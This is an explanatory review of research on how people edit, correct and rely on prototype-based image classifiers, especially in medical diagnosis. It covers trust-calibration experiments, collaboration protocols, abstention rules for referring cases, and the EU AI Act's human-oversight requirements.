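Several of these methods need a rule for combining people's judgments. R3 averages six ratings, ProSeNet's researchers counted votes, and ProtoPDebug's bird experiment required 80 per cent agreement. An average can hide disagreement, since three ratings of 5 and three of 1 average 3, just like six ratings of 3. If all six people rate a prototype 3, they all find it mediocre. If they split between 5 and 1, they probably see different things in it, and any change will displease half of them.

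Users sometimes disagree because of the question they are asked. In the YoursProtoP study, users agreed on only 50 per cent of the labels for pets, compared with about a third if they had chosen at random among the three labels. Michalski and colleagues think that many of these prototypes mixed more than two concepts, so participants had to force the concepts into two groups. They suggest splitting such prototypes in several rounds.

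Experts may also agree on what a patch shows but disagree about whether it is a valid sign of disease. Voting is risky because five novices can outvote the one specialist who recognises a rare sign. It would be better to test the claim on patients whose diagnosis a biopsy or later illness has confirmed, preferably at several hospitals so that a confounder at one hospital doesn't decide the result. If the evidence remains unclear, developers can keep both versions of the prototype as candidates and record who objected and why.

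### Whether one user's edits should change the model for everyone

YoursProtoP's developers want users to adapt explanations to their own needs, and Li, Netzorg and colleagues suggest that people could train reward models on their own preferences. Personal edits seem harmless in an app that identifies birds, but in a hospital they could give two doctors different diagnoses for the same image. In the invented two-class case, removing just the ruler prototype reversed the diagnosis. The hospital would have to test every doctor's copy to know how accurate each one is.

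Applying each edit to the shared model immediately would avoid this inconsistency, but one person's mistake would affect every patient. A sensible compromise is to let doctors correct individual cases freely, as in CSR, and to treat repeated corrections as proposals for an edit. A second expert can review the proposal, and developers can test it on separate cases before releasing it to everyone. They can keep the old version in case they need to go back.

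Users can still personalise anything that doesn't enter the calculation. One radiologist may view ten patches for each prototype and another only two, or they may give the same prototype different names. But splitting a prototype may change the diagnosis, even if the user only wants a clearer explanation, because the program retrains its filters and weights.

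## Does correcting a model calibrate people's trust in it?

Researchers have found signs that correcting a model can make people either more or less willing to rely on it. A doctor who has removed a ruler prototype may be more willing to follow the edited model on her next patient because she had a say in how it works, or less willing because she has just been looking at its faults.

Trust and reliance are calibrated when they match the model's actual quality. After editing the model, the doctor should rely on it more only if her edit made it more accurate, and less only if the faults she found still affect its predictions. The main experiments used forecasting formulas, an image search and ordinary or simulated classifiers, not prototype classifiers, so applying their results to prototypes involves some guesswork.

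### Adjusting a forecast

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) studied why people avoid a formula once they know it makes mistakes, even if their own mistakes are larger. Participants predicted a high school student's percentile in a maths test from nine facts about the student, and earned a bonus for accuracy. They could instead use forecasts from a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

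In the first experiment, with 288 people, most participants had to choose between the model's forecasts and their own before they made 20 predictions. Only 32 per cent of those who couldn't change the model's forecasts chose to use them, compared with 76 per cent of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73 per cent of those who could overrule ten of the 20.

A second experiment, with 816 people, varied how far participants could adjust the model's forecasts. When they could not adjust them at all, 47 per cent chose the model. When they could adjust them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71, 71 and 68 per cent chose it. A limit of 2 allows almost no correction, since someone who thinks a forecast of 60 should be 80 can raise it only to 62. People apparently wanted some say in the result, but the size of the limit made no measurable difference to how many chose the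 model.

The effect lasted after people had seen the model make errors. In a third experiment, 818 participants made ten forecasts with a method the researchers assigned, learned how far off the forecasts were, and chose a method for ten more. Of those who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts, 30 per cent chose to use the model without changes, compared with 12 per cent of those who had not. Part of this gap may have arisen because the second group had made no forecasts of their own and so hadn't learned how inaccurate theirs would be.

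People who relied on the model made more accurate forecasts here. In the second round, people who used only their own judgement were off by 24.5 percentiles on average, and people who used the model unchanged were off by 18.2. Those who adjusted it by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9, which is not significantly better than the model alone. But the model was better than the participants throughout, so the experiments can't show whether people would also be more likely to choose a bad model if they could adjust it. In a further experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants another person's forecasts instead of the model's. The option to adjust these forecasts raised the share of participants who chose them from 21 to 41 per cent, about the same increase as for the model (46 to 69 per cent).

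These adjustments are overrides, which give a different kind of control than edits do. The doctor who removes a prototype changes all later predictions, but she cannot choose any of them.

### Steering a search for similar images

*Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms during Medical Decision-Making* (2019) introduces SMILY, a search program that gave pathologists more varied forms of control. A neural network turns each image of a tissue sample into a list of 128 numbers, and the program retrieves the images with the most similar lists.

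If the results aren't what a pathologist was looking for, she can refine the search by region, example or concept without changing the network. She can crop the image to one gland and search with the crop. She can pick a few good results, and the program then averages the 128 numbers that represent each one and searches with that average. She can also move a slider for a concept such as "fused glands". The researchers built each slider by training a simple classifier to separate images with and without the concept, which gives a direction in the space of 128 numbers. Moving the slider to 0.5 adds half of that direction to the numbers that represent her image.

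With all three tools, users got results that showed more of the feature they wanted. Pathologists rated how strongly the feature was present on a scale from 1 to 7, without knowing which results came from a refined search. The average rating rose from 2.8 to 5.3 with cropping, from 2.8 to 4.6 with examples and from 2.6 to 5.4 with sliders.

Twelve other pathologists then each diagnosed six difficult prostate images, three with SMILY and three with an ordinary list of similar images. They rated both tools out of 7 on two aspects of trust, capability and benevolence. SMILY averaged 6.0 for capability and 5.8 for benevolence, compared with 4.7 and 2.6 for the ordinary list. The pathologists also found SMILY less effort to use. They were not significantly more accurate or more confident in their diagnoses with SMILY, but with 36 diagnoses per interface, the study could have detected only a large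 difference.

The higher trust may be partly justified, because SMILY found more relevant images. But the program didn't offer its own diagnosis, so the study couldn't measure whether pathologists followed good advice and rejected bad advice. The slider retrieves images with fused glands even when the patient's sample has none. This helps a pathologist explore a hypothesis, but it could also give her convincing images in support of a wrong one.

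### Correcting a classifier's errors

People who corrected errors one at a time trusted the system less. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, showed 153 Mechanical Turk workers 90 photographs in three rounds, with boxes around the faces that a program had supposedly detected. The researchers had drawn the boxes themselves, putting some around other objects and leaving some faces unmarked.

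In half of the conditions, people only had to mark each result as right or wrong. In the other half, they also had to delete wrong boxes and draw missing ones. The researchers told them that the program would learn from these corrections between rounds, but the corrections had no effect. The program's accuracy rose from 70 to 90 per cent, stayed at 80 or fell from 90 to 70, depending on the group.

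People who corrected the boxes gave the program lower trust ratings and lower accuracy estimates, whichever way its accuracy was moving. They noticed the direction, and those who saw it improve were more convinced that the program used their corrections properly than those who saw no change. But this didn't make up for the loss of trust. Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that people remember errors better if they have had to repair them.

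It is less clear that trust should have differed between the improving and the worsening program. Each made 18 errors in total, so someone rating the whole session had no reason to prefer either, but someone thinking about the next photograph should have preferred the improving one, which had just reached 90 per cent. The questionnaire didn't separate these two judgements.

In a follow-up, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, the same researchers (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) tried to find out what caused the effect. They kept the face detector at 80 per cent accuracy and separately varied whether people redrew the boxes and whether they believed the program was learning from them. The belief made no significant difference. People who redrew boxes thought the program had changed more for the worse, but the differences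 in estimated accuracy and trust were not statistically significant, although the abstract states that feedback lowered both. The 107 participants included two groups from the earlier study, so this is not an independent replication.

Two further experiments, with 144 online workers and 94 students, used a classifier that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. It highlighted the five words that had contributed most to each decision. Some participants only read the results, some corrected the labels, and some also chose better words. The groups did not differ significantly in trust or in their estimates of accuracy.

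Honeycutt and colleagues think the effect on trust depends on the type of correction. Whether a box contains a face is clear-cut, so drawing one is a chore that highlights an obvious mistake. People can reasonably disagree about which five words matter most, so choosing them may feel more like teaching the program one's own way of thinking. The researchers acknowledge that they never varied the type of correction directly, and that the text classifier gave explanations while the face detector did not.

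Neither version led to good calibration. Both systems' accuracy stayed constant in this follow-up, but participants thought the face detector was getting worse and the text classifier was getting better, whether or not they gave feedback.

Prototype editing involves both types of correction. Most people would agree that a ruler is not a symptom, but how to split a prototype of mixed wing patterns is more a matter of opinion. If the researchers are right, removing rulers could lower trust more than splitting prototypes would.

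### Looking for faults on purpose

In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) measured people's reliance on an AI as well as their impressions of it. They hoped that practice in finding the AI's errors would teach people when to follow it. The 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, first alone and then with the AI's answer and highlighted words. Each participant judged ten reviews before the error-finding exercise and ten after it, and the AI was right on 80 per cent of each set.

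In between, three groups debugged the AI on eight reviews. They marked whether its answer was right, corrected the highlighting, and then learned what they had missed. One group saw the cases in random order, one began with the AI's successes, and one began with wrong answers and unhelpful highlighting. A control group judged eight more reviews in the normal way. Debugging didn't change the AI that participants used afterwards.

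The table gives the results before and after debugging, in per cent.

| Measure | All debugging groups, before | All debugging groups, after | Faults-first group, before | Faults-first group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with advice | 67 | 63 | 68 | 63 |
| Final answers that agreed with the AI | 68 | 66 | 71 | 66 |
| Switches to the AI after disagreement | 34 | 28 | 39 | 29 |
| Relative AI reliance | 38 | 30 | 43 | 29 |
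| Relative self-reliance | 64 | 61 | 59 | 61 |

After debugging, people accepted less of the AI's good advice, while their relative self-reliance (how often they correctly rejected its bad advice) hardly changed. Because the AI was more accurate than the participants, relying on it less made their decisions less accurate.

He and colleagues attribute this to early exposure to the AI's weaknesses. A bad first impression, they argue, leads people to underestimate the system and then to ignore it when it is right. The larger drop in the faults-first group fits this explanation. They also suggest that debugging may have made the highlighted words seem less plausible.

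The evidence for this explanation is weak. Most of the changes in reliance were not statistically significant, and they did not differ significantly between the four groups, including the control group. Tiredness could therefore have contributed, since the session took 51 minutes on average. Participants had also judged ten reviews with the AI before they saw the debugging cases, so those cases did not form their first impression of it. Across all groups, participants underrated the AI equally in both sets of ten reviews, estimating on average that it had got 5.8 right when it had got eight right each time.

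The choice of cases may matter more than their order. The AI was wrong on half of the debugging cases but only a fifth of the others. The researchers chose this mix to encourage criticism without revealing the AI's accuracy, but anyone who took it as typical had good reason to rely on the AI less. An expert who looks for rulers in a set of prototypes may also conclude that the AI is less reliable than it is, because the set doesn't show how often each ruler prototype affects a diagnosis.

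### Why the results differ

The studies gave people different kinds of control and measured different things.

| Task | What people could change | Did their changes take effect? | Did the system improve? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student forecasts | Single forecasts | Yes, immediately | No | More people chose the model |
| Image search | The search | Yes, immediately | The network stayed the same, but results became more relevant | Higher trust, no clear change in accuracy |
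| Face detector (2020) | Boxes | Only on the screen | In one version, but not because of the corrections | Lower trust and lower estimates of accuracy |
| Textbook passages | Labels and highlighted words | Only on the screen | No | No significant effect of feedback |
| Hotel reviews | Verdicts and highlighted words | Only on the screen | No | Less reliance, mostly not significant |

People reacted well when their action changed a result they were about to use. A forecaster who moved a prediction from 60 to 62 submitted 62, and a pathologist who moved a slider got different images. People who corrected the system's mistakes on faces and hotel reviews did extra work and got nothing they could use. This difference may explain why control had opposite effects, although no experiment compared the two situations directly.

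A promise that the system will learn doesn't seem to be enough, since that promise made no difference in the face detector follow-up. It could even do harm if people notice that nothing happens. Honeycutt and colleagues cite older research in which people trusted a team leader less if the leader ignored their input, and users of adaptive software became frustrated when they couldn't see what their feedback had changed. For prototype classifiers, this is a reason to prefer fast methods such as Proto-RSet over slow retraining.

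The results are also hard to compare because only the forecasting and hotel review studies recorded whether people followed a model. The pathologists and the people who corrected faces filled in questionnaires about their attitudes, which can change without a change in reliance, as the sonographers' confidence did.

One result does suggest calibration. In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, Teso and Kersting report a user study in which explaining the model during interactive learning could increase trust in it. According to Honeycutt and colleagues, the explanations raised trust when the system was accurate and lowered it when the system was inaccurate. But they attribute this effect to the explanations rather than to the act of correcting the model, and they describe its effect on trust, not reliance.

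*Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025), a dissertation that includes the debugging study, concludes that some explanations and interactive displays may give users an illusion of explanatory depth, meaning that they think they understand a system better than they do. This can lead them to over-rely on it. Someone who has edited a few prototypes could easily overestimate how well she understands the hundreds she never looked at.

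### Measuring reliance before and after a prototype edit

In the user study of Proto-RSet, the edits didn't make the model any better on photographs without coloured squares, so it would have been a mistake to rely on it more for those photographs afterwards. The study didn't measure how participants would have used the edited models.

A direct test could start with a similar model. Participants would first classify a set of photographs alone and then again with the model's prediction and prototypes, so that researchers could calculate relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. After the editing stage, participants would repeat both steps with new photographs of equal difficulty.

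The experiment needs four groups to separate the effect of editing from the effect of having a better model. The first group edits the model and then uses the edited version. The second makes the same kind of edits but unknowingly continues with the original. The third edits nothing and receives a version that someone in the first group edited. The fourth also edits nothing and uses the original. Everyone should see some practice cases with the correct answers before the final set, because people can't adjust to a change in quality they can't notice.

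The photographs also have to include some that the edit affects and some that it doesn't. Suppose the original model is right on 60 per cent of photographs with a misleading square and 80 per cent of the others, and the edited model is right on 80 per cent of both. Calibrated users would follow the edited model more often on photographs with a square and about as often as before on the rest. If people who edited also follow it more on the rest, they trust it too much. If the second group relies more on a model that hasn't changed, the feeling of control explains the increase.

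Such an experiment would need many participants. He et al. calculated that they needed 230 for their four groups. Most studies can't recruit that many clinicians, so it would make sense to begin with lay people classifying birds. A fifth group could make an edit that harms the model, such as removing a prototype that looks like background but responds to the bird. These participants would rely on the model less only if they recognised that their own correction had made it worse.

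## How should a decision be divided between person and model?

Editing the model changes how it classifies later patients, but a hospital still has to decide whether the doctor or the model assesses each patient first, how much of the model's answer the doctor sees, and when a case should go to the doctor alone. Researchers have proposed rules for each stage of a decision, from training before first use to review afterwards. None of the experiments that tested these rules on people used a prototype classifier, but most of the rules could be used with one.

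### Examples before first use

Doctors may rely on a model more sensibly if they know where it succeeds and fails before they start using it. In *Interactive Example-based Explanations to Improve Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI*, Lee, Ng and colleagues (2024) tried to teach this to therapists who work with stroke patients. Their neural network rated videos of patients raising a hand to the mouth, as if drinking from a cup.

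The team first asked ten therapists what they would want from an introduction to such a system. The therapists ranked similar examples slightly above other kinds of explanation. They also wanted to know how well the model had rated those examples and how much therapists had agreed about them. The finished display places an exercise on a map of the training data and marks the five most similar exercises, which users can open to see these details. In the income and profession tasks, a similar display of true labels beside the model's predictions had exposed the model's mistakes.

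Sixteen therapists then used two versions of the system in random order. Both versions showed the model's rating and the three movement features that had influenced it most, and one also showed the examples. With each version, the therapists rated eight exercises alone and then again with the model's help. The model was wrong on four of the eight. The table gives the therapists' F1 scores in per cent.

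| Cases | Features only: alone | Features only: with AI | Features and examples: alone | Features and examples: with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 81 | 78 | 86 | 84 |
| AI right | 84 | 88 | 87 | 88 |
| AI wrong | 79 | 68 | 86 | 79 |

Wrong advice lowered the therapists' scores by 11 points without the examples and by 7 points with them. This is weak evidence that the examples helped, because the same therapists' unaided scores also differed by 5 points between the two versions. The cases in one version may have been easier.

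Therapists' final decisions were right 88.9 per cent of the time without the examples and 89.6 per cent with them. Lee and colleagues give the gain as 2.7 points in another version of the paper, but the table there has the same two percentages, so the correct figure is 0.7. With 16 therapists and eight cases, that is one or two decisions. Therapists took 45 seconds per case with the examples instead of 60, although some found the interactive parts confusing.

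### Disclosing the model's limits

Developers can also tell people directly what a model does badly. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 418 people in the UK. Participants saw an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Each assessment included a melanoma score, a map of influential pixels and a reliability score, which measured how closely the image resembled the training data.

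All five groups first learned how to read the display. One group saw no example predictions, one saw two confident predictions, one saw two unconfident predictions, and one saw one of each. The fifth group also saw one of each, and learned that blurring, rotating or brightening a photograph can change the AI's answer considerably, even though the lesion is the same.

It made no difference whether the examples were confident or unconfident. The clearest contrast was between people who had learned about the effects of blurring and rotation and people who had seen no examples. Surprisingly, those who knew about the weakness trusted the predictions more, giving an average rating of 73 out of 100 against 67. They had also received more information, and openness about a fault may make a system seem more trustworthy.

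It isn't clear which group's ratings were better calibrated. Ventura and colleagues compared them with six measures of the model's performance, and the gap between rating and measure differed significantly between the groups for only three. Trust also didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases, but participants never found out the correct diagnoses, so they had little basis for adjusting it.

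Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. The five sets of cases explained about 31 per cent of the variation in how far people's trust was from the benchmarks. But several benchmarks differed between sets, so this distance would have varied even if everyone had given identical ratings. The sets explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in trust itself.

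The participants rated their trust but made no diagnoses, so the experiment can't show whether any introduction would have changed their reliance. A sensible introduction to a prototype classifier would add practice cases with correct answers, including a few where the model matched a ruler. These cases need careful selection, since the hotel review study suggests that a practice set full of errors may lead people to rely on the model too little.

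### Who judges first

A doctor can record her own diagnosis before seeing the model's, or see the model's from the start. In *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) call such arrangements collaboration protocols and compare the two orders in two studies. In one, 12 radiologists looked for injuries in 240 knee MRI scans, with a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. In the other, 44 cardiology residents and specialists read 20 ECGs with a simulated AI that was right 70 per cent of the time.

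In the human-first protocol, doctors could revise their diagnosis after seeing the AI's. In the AI-first protocol, the AI's diagnosis appeared with the case. Some conditions added an explanation, either a heat map for the knees or a short text for the ECGs. A cardiologist wrote the texts and made 40 per cent of them wrong or not quite relevant. The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses.

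| Protocol | Knees, less expert | Knees, more expert | ECGs, novices | ECGs, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77 | 81 | 45 | 66 |
| Human first | 84 | 85 | 63 | 68 |
| Human first, with explanation | 73 | 80 | 67 | 69 |
| AI first | 81 | 85 | 83 | 82 |
| AI first, with explanation | 83 | 86 | 82 | 82 |

On average, doctors in both studies were significantly more accurate when the AI answered first than when they did. In the knee study, though, this advantage came entirely from the conditions with heat maps; without them, doctors did at least as well when they answered first. The less expert radiologists did worse when they answered first and had a heat map than they had alone, but there were only four of them. Each radiologist also saw different scans under each protocol, so some of the differences may reflect how hard the scans were.

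The ECG result is much larger and doesn't depend on the explanations. The AI is right 70 per cent of the time, so doctors who accept all of its correct answers must also correctly diagnose 40 per cent of the cases it gets wrong to reach 82 per cent. That is plausible for doctors who score between 45 and 66 per cent alone. But different people used the two protocols. Although the researchers balanced the groups for expertise, only the human-first group gave unaided diagnoses, so nobody can check whether the AI-first group would have done better anyway.

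Cabitza and colleagues suggest that doctors who have committed to a diagnosis tend to defend it, even against good advice. The experts in the human-first group gained only two points from seeing the AI's answer. This fits the skin study reported by MIT News, in which people deferred more to an AI if they saw its explanation before making their own diagnosis. More deference helps if the AI is usually more accurate than the person, but otherwise it does harm.

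Despite their results, Cabitza and colleagues recommend using the human-first protocol when a hospital introduces a system and at regular intervals afterwards. It keeps doctors in practice and records what they would have decided alone. This record showed that the AI changed about one decision in 20 in the knee study and three in 20 in the ECG study, and that just under half of these changes led to a mistake. A hospital that always shows the AI's answer first can't count such mistakes or calculate relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance.

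### Making people think before they accept

Asking for a first judgement is one kind of cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts the habit of accepting an answer without much thought. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three of them on Mechanical Turk. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and others saw it only if they clicked a button.

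The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that had fewer carbohydrates but a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and showed the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity for each. For a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the ingredient that participants should have removed. In two comparison conditions, people saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. One of these conditions also included a note when the AI was unsure. The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to remove, in per cent.

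| Measure | No AI | Immediate advice | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49 | 8 | 27 |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64 | 48 |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance, but much of it remained. People would still have done much better without the AI on the meals it got wrong. Their accuracy over all meals hardly changed because they did slightly worse on the meals the AI got right, where the averages imply a fall from about 72 to 67 per cent. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A hospital may accept several unnecessary follow-up appointments to avoid one missed cancer.

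The three forcing functions did not differ significantly, so there is no evidence that deciding first works better than a delay. This matters in a clinic, where a doctor can look at the image while she waits but may resent entering every diagnosis twice.

People's dislike of these steps is less certain than Buçinca and colleagues suggest in their abstract, where they state that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. When they compared the groups directly, only the complexity rating differed significantly (2.95 with forcing and 2.64 without, on a five-point scale). Trust was 3.72 with forcing and 3.91 without, and the wish to use the system often was 3.62 and 3.78. The evidence for dislike is mainly a correlation. People who liked or trusted the system more did worse on the meals it got wrong, perhaps because they checked its suggestions less carefully.

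The benefit may also differ between people. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of completely correct replacements from 2 to 11 per cent among people who enjoy demanding mental work. Among the others, the share rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Both groups gained about equally when answers were scored only on which ingredient to remove.

A prototype display could include its own forcing step, such as having the doctor reject any matches she finds unconvincing before she sees the class scores. She would then have to look at the pictures, which a 30-second delay doesn't guarantee. But she may still accept a match that looks convincing even if the model made it for a bad reason.

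### Evidence for each option instead of a recommendation

Cognitive forcing usually still ends with the AI recommending an answer. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes leaving out the recommendation. In his "evaluative AI", the person considers several options, and the program presents evidence for and against each. This is meant to support the person's own reasoning instead of asking them to accept or reject the AI's conclusion.

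A prototype classifier already computes much of this evidence, because it compares each image with the prototypes of every class. In the invented two-class case, a display could list what each prototype contributes to class A or class B and hide the totals and probabilities. If the doctor sees that prototype A1 is a patch of ruler, she can ignore its points and compare the rest.

Evidence against a class is harder to supply. ProtoPNet's training pushes negative weights towards zero, so hardly anything in the calculation counts directly against a diagnosis. The display could point out typical signs of class A that matched only weakly, such as A2, which had a similarity score of 0.4. But a weak match may mean that the sign is missing, the photograph doesn't show it, or the prototype is a poor example of it. ProtoTree can show directly that its decision depended on a missing feature.

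No published experiment appears to have tested a prototype classifier in this role. The closest is a task in HIVE, where people used ProtoPNet's explanations to choose among four species without being told which one the model predicted. They were right only slightly more than half the time.

Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, in *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, designed a study to test a related idea with medical students and clinicians. Participants see two competing diagnoses, each with arguments in its favour, either from one system or from two systems that argue against each other. The researchers plan to measure accuracy, confidence, and whether people feel the decision is their own. They were still collecting data when they published the design.

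The comparison will be difficult to interpret because everyone gets five cases with an ordinary recommendation first and then five with competing diagnoses, so practice or tiredness could explain a difference. Fregosi and colleagues also write the arguments to be persuasive, including those for the wrong diagnosis. This fairly tests whether people can judge between the arguments, but it also shows a risk of the format, since a program that always argues for two options can make a poor option look respectable.

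Leaving out the prediction may also discard the model's most useful output, since the prediction accounted for most of the improvement in the fetal ultrasound study. Cabitza and colleagues describe an experiment by Tschandl and colleagues (2020) in which 302 clinicians diagnosed skin lesions with different forms of AI support. Probabilities for all the possible diagnoses improved their accuracy, while similar pictures with known diagnoses did not. A reasonable compromise would be to show the probability of each diagnosis next to its prototypes, without recommending one.

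### When the model should hand over the case

Sometimes the prototypes don't favour one class clearly enough to be useful, and the model can abstain and refer the case to a person. Fischer, Hammer and Wersing (2015), in *Efficient Rejection Strategies for Prototype-Based Classification*, describe a simple rule for this. Call the distance from the new case to the nearest prototype of the winning class d₁, and the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class d₂. Then

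relative similarity = (d₂ − d₁) / (d₂ + d₁)

If d₁ is 2 and d₂ is 3, the result is (3 − 2) / (3 + 2), or 0.2. It would be 0 if both prototypes were equally near, and 1 if the case matched the winning prototype exactly. The model refers any case whose result falls below a chosen threshold, so it would refer this case at a threshold of 0.25 but classify it at 0.15.

The rule can also catch images that resemble nothing in the training data. The distances from an image to two prototypes can't differ by more than the distance between those prototypes. If the prototypes are 3 apart and the image is 30 from the nearer one, it is at most 33 from the other. Its relative similarity is therefore at most 3/63, or about 0.05, so the model refers the image to a person. Softmax doesn't provide this protection, because it depends only on the gap between class scores.

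ProtoPNet needs a small adaptation because it adds up the contributions of many prototypes, so the class with the highest total may not have the nearest single prototype. Developers could take d₁ from the class the model predicts. The result is then negative whenever another class has a nearer prototype, which is a good reason to refer the case.

To set the threshold, developers need cases with known answers. Suppose a model is right about 900 of 1,000 test cases, and at a threshold of 0.1 it would refer 150 cases to doctors, including 50 it would have got wrong. It would be right about 800 of the remaining 850, raising its accuracy from 90 to 94 per cent. But patients benefit overall only if the doctors do better than the model on the 150 referred cases. The model would have been right about 100 of them, or 67 per cent. If the doctors are right about 70 per cent, the total rises from 900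 to 905. If they are right about 60 per cent, it falls to 890, despite their extra work. The doctors could do this poorly, because cases that are ambiguous for the model may also be hard for people.

Abstention also doesn't catch predictions that are confident for a bad reason. A ruler in the photograph may match a ruler prototype almost perfectly, which gives a high relative similarity and a confident wrong diagnosis. The distances are reliable only if the network encodes images well, and PIP-Net's failure to abstain on bird photographs is a reason to be cautious about trusting them.

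### One case from first judgement to review

This invented case combines several of these rules. A doctor photographs a mole with a ruler beside it to show its size. The model is the one with two classes and four prototypes, where class A is cancer, class B is benign, and prototype A1 is a patch of ruler. The developers have set the referral threshold at 0.1.

The doctor examines the photograph alone and records "benign, fairly sure". She notes that the mole has an even colour and a regular border. The program shows her the model's output only after she has done this.

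The program first checks whether the model should abstain. The best match for cancer is A1, with a similarity score of 0.9, and the best match for benign is B1, with 0.6. In ProtoPNet's formula, these scores correspond to distances of about 0.83 and 1.10. The relative similarity is (1.10 − 0.83) / (1.10 + 0.83), or 0.14. This is above the threshold, so the model gives its probabilities, 69 per cent for cancer and 31 per cent for benign.

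The display shows the prototypes for both classes side by side. The doctor sees that A1 has matched the ruler and supplies 1.8 of the 2.2 points for cancer. Without it, the scores would be 0.4 for cancer and 1.4 for benign, which agrees with her first judgement. She shouldn't treat this as confirmation, because the remaining prototypes may be poor and discounting A1 doesn't prove that the mole is benign. She therefore re-examines the mole under magnification, finds nothing suspicious, and keeps her diagnosis. Because a missed cancer would be serious, she also arranges a follow-up.

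She then flags A1 and writes "matches ruler, not skin". The program saves her note with the photograph, the model version, her first judgement, the matches she saw and her final decision. The model does not change, but her colleagues can see the warning when A1 next appears.

Later, a second expert looks at the training patches that match A1 most strongly and confirms that they show rulers. The developers count how many diagnoses depend on A1 and try removing it. They test the edited model on lesions photographed with and without a ruler, and on other cases with confirmed diagnoses. If it passes, they release it as a new version. If the mole turns out to be cancer after all, they record this too, because the ruler was a bad reason even though the model's answer was right.

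### Why an override should not change the live model

It can make sense to leave the model unchanged after a doctor has corrected it. Her override shows only that she disagreed with one answer. She may have relied on something that isn't in the picture, or she may have been wrong.

Mistaken overrides can outnumber correct ones when the model is good. In the example condition of the stroke study by Lee and colleagues, therapists rejected about 90 per cent of the model's wrong ratings and 11 per cent of its right ones. Half of the ratings were wrong, so most of the rejections were justified. Suppose the therapists behaved the same way with a model that gets 900 of 1,000 cases right. They would reject about 90 of its 100 wrong answers and about 100 of its 900 right ones. More than half of their overrides would be mistakes, and a model that learned from each override immediately would learn those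 mistakes. People might reject less advice from a better model, but developers can't assume they will.

Overrides are also a biased sample of the model's faults. Doctors override answers that look wrong to them, so the program would never learn from a correct diagnosis that depended on a ruler in the image, or from an error that the doctor shared. Finding those faults requires confirmed diagnoses and regular checks of the prototypes.

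A live model that changes after every override would also be hard to supervise. Two patients with identical photographs could get different diagnoses on the same afternoon. Last month's accuracy figures would be for a model the hospital no longer uses, and after a serious error, investigators might be unable to work out which version the doctor saw. The editing experiments showed that changing even one prototype can shift the weights of others. But while a correction waits for review, the faulty prototype stays in use. If the fault is dangerous, the hospital can warn users at once or stop using the model until the developers have tested a correction.

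### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, decide not to use the system, and stop it safely.

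The article requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much. An override button alone is therefore not enough. A short warning in the training material may not help much either, since people in the skin-lesion experiment who learned about a weakness of the model ended up trusting it more.

The law leaves most of the design open. The safeguards have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. Article 14 doesn't require prototypes or any other kind of explanation, and it doesn't specify whether the doctor or the model should judge first. It also doesn't generally require a person to check every output. The rules are stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two qualified people usually have to confirm each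 match separately before anyone acts on it.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and the later one is for AI in products already subject to EU safety law. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this second group includes diagnostic software that an outside body has to assess as a medical device.
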